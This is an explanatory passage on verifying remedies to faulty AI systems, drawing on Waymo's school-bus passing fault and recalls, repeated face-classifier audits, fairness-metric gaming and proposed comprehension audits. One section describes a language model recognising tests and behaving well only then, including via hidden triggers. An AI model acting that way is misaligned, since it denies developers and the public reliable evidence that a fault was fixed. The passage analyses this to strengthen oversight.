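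Voluntary remedies can be much faster than those that follow legal action. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o three days after it finished releasing the faulty update. More than five years passed between the government's first complaint about Meta's housing ads and the date of Meta's final targets, and the Allstate case took about six years to settle. Developers also know their systems better than a judge does. The threat of a lawsuit can discourage them from looking for faults, as it does at some lenders.

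These cases cannot show whether voluntary or court-ordered remedies work better on average. Disputes reach a court mostly when the organisation has refused to act or denies the fault, so courts order remedies in the harder cases. Many voluntary repairs never become public, whether they worked or not.

A regulator or court can get some of the benefits of both by ordering a result by a deadline and leaving the method to the developer. The Meta settlement did this, with an outside reviewer to check the figures. But the developer then has a reason to meet the target as written and ignore everything else, which in Meta's case included how many people saw an ad.

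## How can anyone tell that a remedy has worked?

A regulator that orders a developer to achieve a result has to check whether the developer achieved it, and a developer that repairs a system voluntarily also needs to know whether the repair worked. A drop in errors is weak evidence on its own, because the errors may have moved to other people, or the system may have handled fewer difficult cases. A series of checks can rule out most of these explanations, starting with quick tests on stored cases and ending with measurements of harm, which take longer.

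### From stored cases to real use

Suppose the developers of the Adelaide hip-fracture detector retrain it to read deformed hips. They first rerun the old version on the films it misread. If the old version now reads them correctly, the fault was somewhere else, perhaps in how a hospital's machine processed the image, and correct readings of those films by the new version would not show that the retraining had worked.

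Next they test the new version on films of deformed hips that they did not use to make it. This rules out the possibility that the model has only learned the old films. If a model is wrong in a share f of cases, the chance of seeing at least one error in n unrelated cases is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| True error rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

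The original audit found only six films of abnormal hips. A detector that still misread 30% of such films would read all six of a new set correctly about 12% of the time.

The developers then repeat the tests that the old version passed, on ordinary hips and on each subgroup, to check whether the repair has caused new errors. Amsterdam's welfare model, for instance, wrongly flagged more women than men after it was reweighted.

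A hospital can now run the new version silently beside the old one, recording its answers for current patients without showing those answers to doctors. This reveals faults that old films would not, such as poor performance on images from a new machine, but it can't show how doctors respond to the answers. To find that out, the hospital first releases the new version to a few departments. Comparing them with departments that use the old version in the same weeks helps rule out a change in season as the cause of any improvement. The hospital also has to choose the right thing to measure. OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group of users, but mostly learned that they liked it.

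Finally, the hospital measures the harm by counting the patients sent home with a broken hip. A better detector may not reduce that number if doctors were already catching the fractures it used to miss. Similarly, the algorithm UK police chose to replace their old face-matching software made no errors in laboratory tests at some thresholds, but only records from real cases can show whether police now question fewer innocent people.

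### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, and wait until it has finished signaling. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that were signaling drivers to stop.

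Waymo later explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. The fault was a side effect of the update, and repeating old tests is meant to catch new errors like this.

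NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Waymo then wrote a fix that prioritized staying still for a school bus over getting out of its way, and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On 20 November the Austin school district (Austin ISD, 2025) wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week. Five of these passes came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that its updates were in place. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

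Those five passes are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. A pass on 1 December is much stronger evidence, because every car had the fix by then. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* quotes the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, making this point.

Waymo disagreed with the district about the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating", Sneed said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Waymo argued that the fix had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If so, a pause would have sent some passengers to drivers who were worse around school buses. But Waymo was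 asking the district to trust a fix that had been on every car for only a few days. A few weeks' pause would have cost Waymo some fares and given both sides time to test the fix with no children present.

Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, reporting 12 traffic citations and no collisions. All the vehicles had received the fix more than three weeks earlier, so the recall put the fault on the public record without changing how the cars drove.

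#### A second cause

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety changes.

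The November fix had changed the car's priorities, but this time a person gave the car the wrong information. Tests of the software alone would not have found this problem, so Waymo would also have to test its remote workers to check the whole system.

Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 passes by the time the board opened its investigation on 23 January. On the same day, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating that collision separately.

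#### The position in late 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. A query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

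Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA's count and Waymo's reply could both be true if the first fix was inadequate and later changes worked. But a citation requires somebody to record a car passing a school bus and pursue the case, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

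Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The second fault resembles the one with school buses, since the car stops and then moves off too soon, but it is unclear whether the causes are related.

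### Why a count needs a rate

Most of the known incidents could have come after the fix even if it prevented most passes. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and NHTSA then had almost a year to find later incidents. Waymo was also running more cars by the end of that year. These invented figures show how much the longer period and larger fleet can matter.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
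|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 8 | 32 |
| Encounters with stopped school buses | 16,000 | 96,000 |
| Illegal passes | 16 | 24 |
| Passes per week | 2 | 0.75 |
| Passes per 1,000 encounters | 1 | 0.25 |

Here 60% of the illegal passes came after the fix, but a car was 75% less likely to pass illegally at each encounter with a bus. The fix would have helped a great deal without solving the problem, since cars still illegally passed 24 buses full of children.

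The real figures do not allow this calculation. NHTSA has kept its total count of incidents confidential, and Waymo has said only that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, according to Education Week. Mileage is easier to obtain, and NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. But a rate per mile, unlike a rate per encounter, would fall if Waymo added more freeway trips, on which cars rarely meet a stopped school bus.

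The choice of measure also affects comparisons with human drivers. Austin's school district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, so Waymo's share is tiny. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* divides by the number of vehicles and gets one pass for every four Waymo cars, compared with one for every 263 other vehicles. This 65-fold difference doesn't account for how often each vehicle meets a school bus, and a taxi that drives all day meets far more of them than a car parked at an office. If each Waymo car met 65 times as many buses as each other vehicle, the two would be equally likely to pass a bus illegally at each encounter.

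The number of recorded passes also depends on how many buses have cameras. Austin has them on all 519 of its school buses. If Waymo expanded mainly in cities without bus cameras, recorded passes per encounter would fall even if the cars drove no better.

A good overall safety record also doesn't show that a particular fault is gone. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the insurer-funded IIHS, found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was 68% lower than human drivers', though it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Those results are relevant to whether the cars should be on the road, but the study did not test how they behave around school buses.

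Controlled tests can reproduce a fault, but it is hard to measure a rare one with them. The district offered Waymo a parking lot and buses for tests in December 2025. If Waymo had tried its cars 20 times with each of seven buses and seen no illegal pass, it could have ruled out only failure rates above about 2%. In the invented example, even the faulty software failed in only 0.1% of encounters.

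### Testing the same face classifiers again

An older example shows what can happen when outsiders publish a fault and then repeat their test. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. It used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were least accurate for women with darker skin.

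Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, using the same photos and adding two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
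| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved, most of all on the group for which they had done worst. Amazon and Kairos had error rates for darker-skinned women in the range that the other three had shown a year earlier. This suggests that being named in public pushed companies to act, and that being able to read about the fault was not enough to make their competitors fix it. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may also have been improving from an even worse start.

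The companies also knew what the test involved. Reusing the photos made the two years comparable, but the photos were no longer new, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other faces. The test also covered only one task. A program that is better at telling men from women in official portraits may be no better at matching a blurred face from a security camera. To check whether a company has fixed the underlying problem, an auditor should keep some photos secret and also test related tasks.

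### Passing an audit without reducing harm

A company can improve its score in a fairness audit without helping anyone, because many fairness metrics measure only the gap between groups. Suppose a landlord's screening program wrongly rejects 10 of 100 good tenants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. A new version wrongly rejects 20 in each group. It would pass an audit for equal error rates because the gap is gone, but the number of people wrongly refused a home has risen from 30 to 40.

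The hospital cost algorithm and Meta's housing ads also did well on the measures chosen for them, but other audits found problems those measures missed. These cases are a reason to keep auditing, and to count the people harmed in each group before and after a repair as well as the difference between groups.

#### A status for verified repairs

Organisations often record a repair as complete once they have installed it. Waymo's recall form shows that every car received the new software, but not how often those cars then passed a stopped school bus.

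*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes that auditors question AI developers' staff about work that AI has largely done for them. The staff would have to explain the design, code and results without AI's help. If they failed, the developer would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work. The developer could lift the restrictions only after an auditor had checked the remedy and changed the audit's status to "Remediation Verified", or after a successful appeal.

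The proposal tests whether people understand a system, not whether it is safe, so staff could explain a model perfectly while it kept making harmful errors. The follow-up also covers only the faults the auditors told the developer to correct, so it could miss new ones. No company has tried the method yet. Still, a similar status would be useful for repairs to high-risk systems because it would stop developers from lifting their own restrictions. In Austin, it would have kept Waymo's cars off the road during school travel hours until an outsider confirmed that the fix worked.

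Auditors would check only a sample of the work. If staff would fail on a quarter of it, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors also choose work that looks risky, such as code that people have barely reviewed.

### When a language model recognises the test

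Testing a hip-fracture detector does not change how it reads a film, but a language model may pick up signs in a prompt that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question, and respond differently than it would to a user. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if training rewarded good behaviour mainly on prompts that look like tests. Betley and colleagues showed that a model can behave well until a particular trigger appears, and the absence of signs of a test could also be a trigger.

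Suppose developers think a repair is equally likely to have worked or failed. A repaired model always passes their test, and a faulty one passes 5% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that the repair worked is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%

Now suppose a faulty model recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It passes in those cases and in 5% of the rest, or 81% of the time altogether. The probability that the repair worked is then

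0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.81) = 55%

When a model recognises that it is being tested, a pass gives developers little new evidence that the repair worked. More tests of the same kind would not help much if the model recognised those too. A failed test would still be strong evidence that the repair had not worked.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations, with private details removed. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. If it gives dangerous advice in one test in 10,000 but in one real conversation in 1,000, the tests understate how often it fails. This comparison requires monitoring after release, so for language models the checks after release matter more than those before it.

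### Who should do the checking?

The developer is usually best placed to do the first checks because it has the old version, the records of what went wrong and staff who know the system. But it also has reasons to find that its repair worked, and it may choose a test that favors it. In 2018, IBM announced that its new face classifier had an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women when tested on IBM's own set of similar photos. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. The two tests were not identical, so the gap does not show that IBM misreported its results, but a customer who saw only IBM's figure would have expected a much lower error rate than Raji and Buolamwini found.

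*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reviews research on internal and external audits. Internal audits can help developers improve a system before release, but the public trusts them less, partly because companies rarely publish the results. External auditors are more independent, but if they start only after release, people may be harmed during the audit. Poor documentation and missing logs also make it harder for outsiders to find out what happened.

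Outsiders can run some checks without special access from the company. Raji and Buolamwini used products that anyone could buy, and Austin's school district used its own cameras. Such tests are cheap and hard for a company to block, but they rarely show why a system failed or how many cases it handled correctly.

Deeper access takes more time and carries more risk. Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors spend months inside a company with access to its code and internal documents. The 17 interviews of 90 minutes would take only about 26 hours a quarter, but experts would need much longer to prepare for them. The company would have to protect trade secrets and customers' data, which each person with access could leak. Few organisations have the skills to do this work, and those that depend on a handful of AI companies for money or access may be reluctant to fail one. Bodkin and colleagues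 suggest mandatory audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor.

Outsiders can sometimes judge a remedy from limited data. To tell whether Waymo's school-bus fix worked, they would mainly need to know how often its cars encountered school buses and how often they passed them illegally, by month and city, checked against camera footage from a few school districts. Waymo could release those figures without revealing its software or its passengers' journeys.
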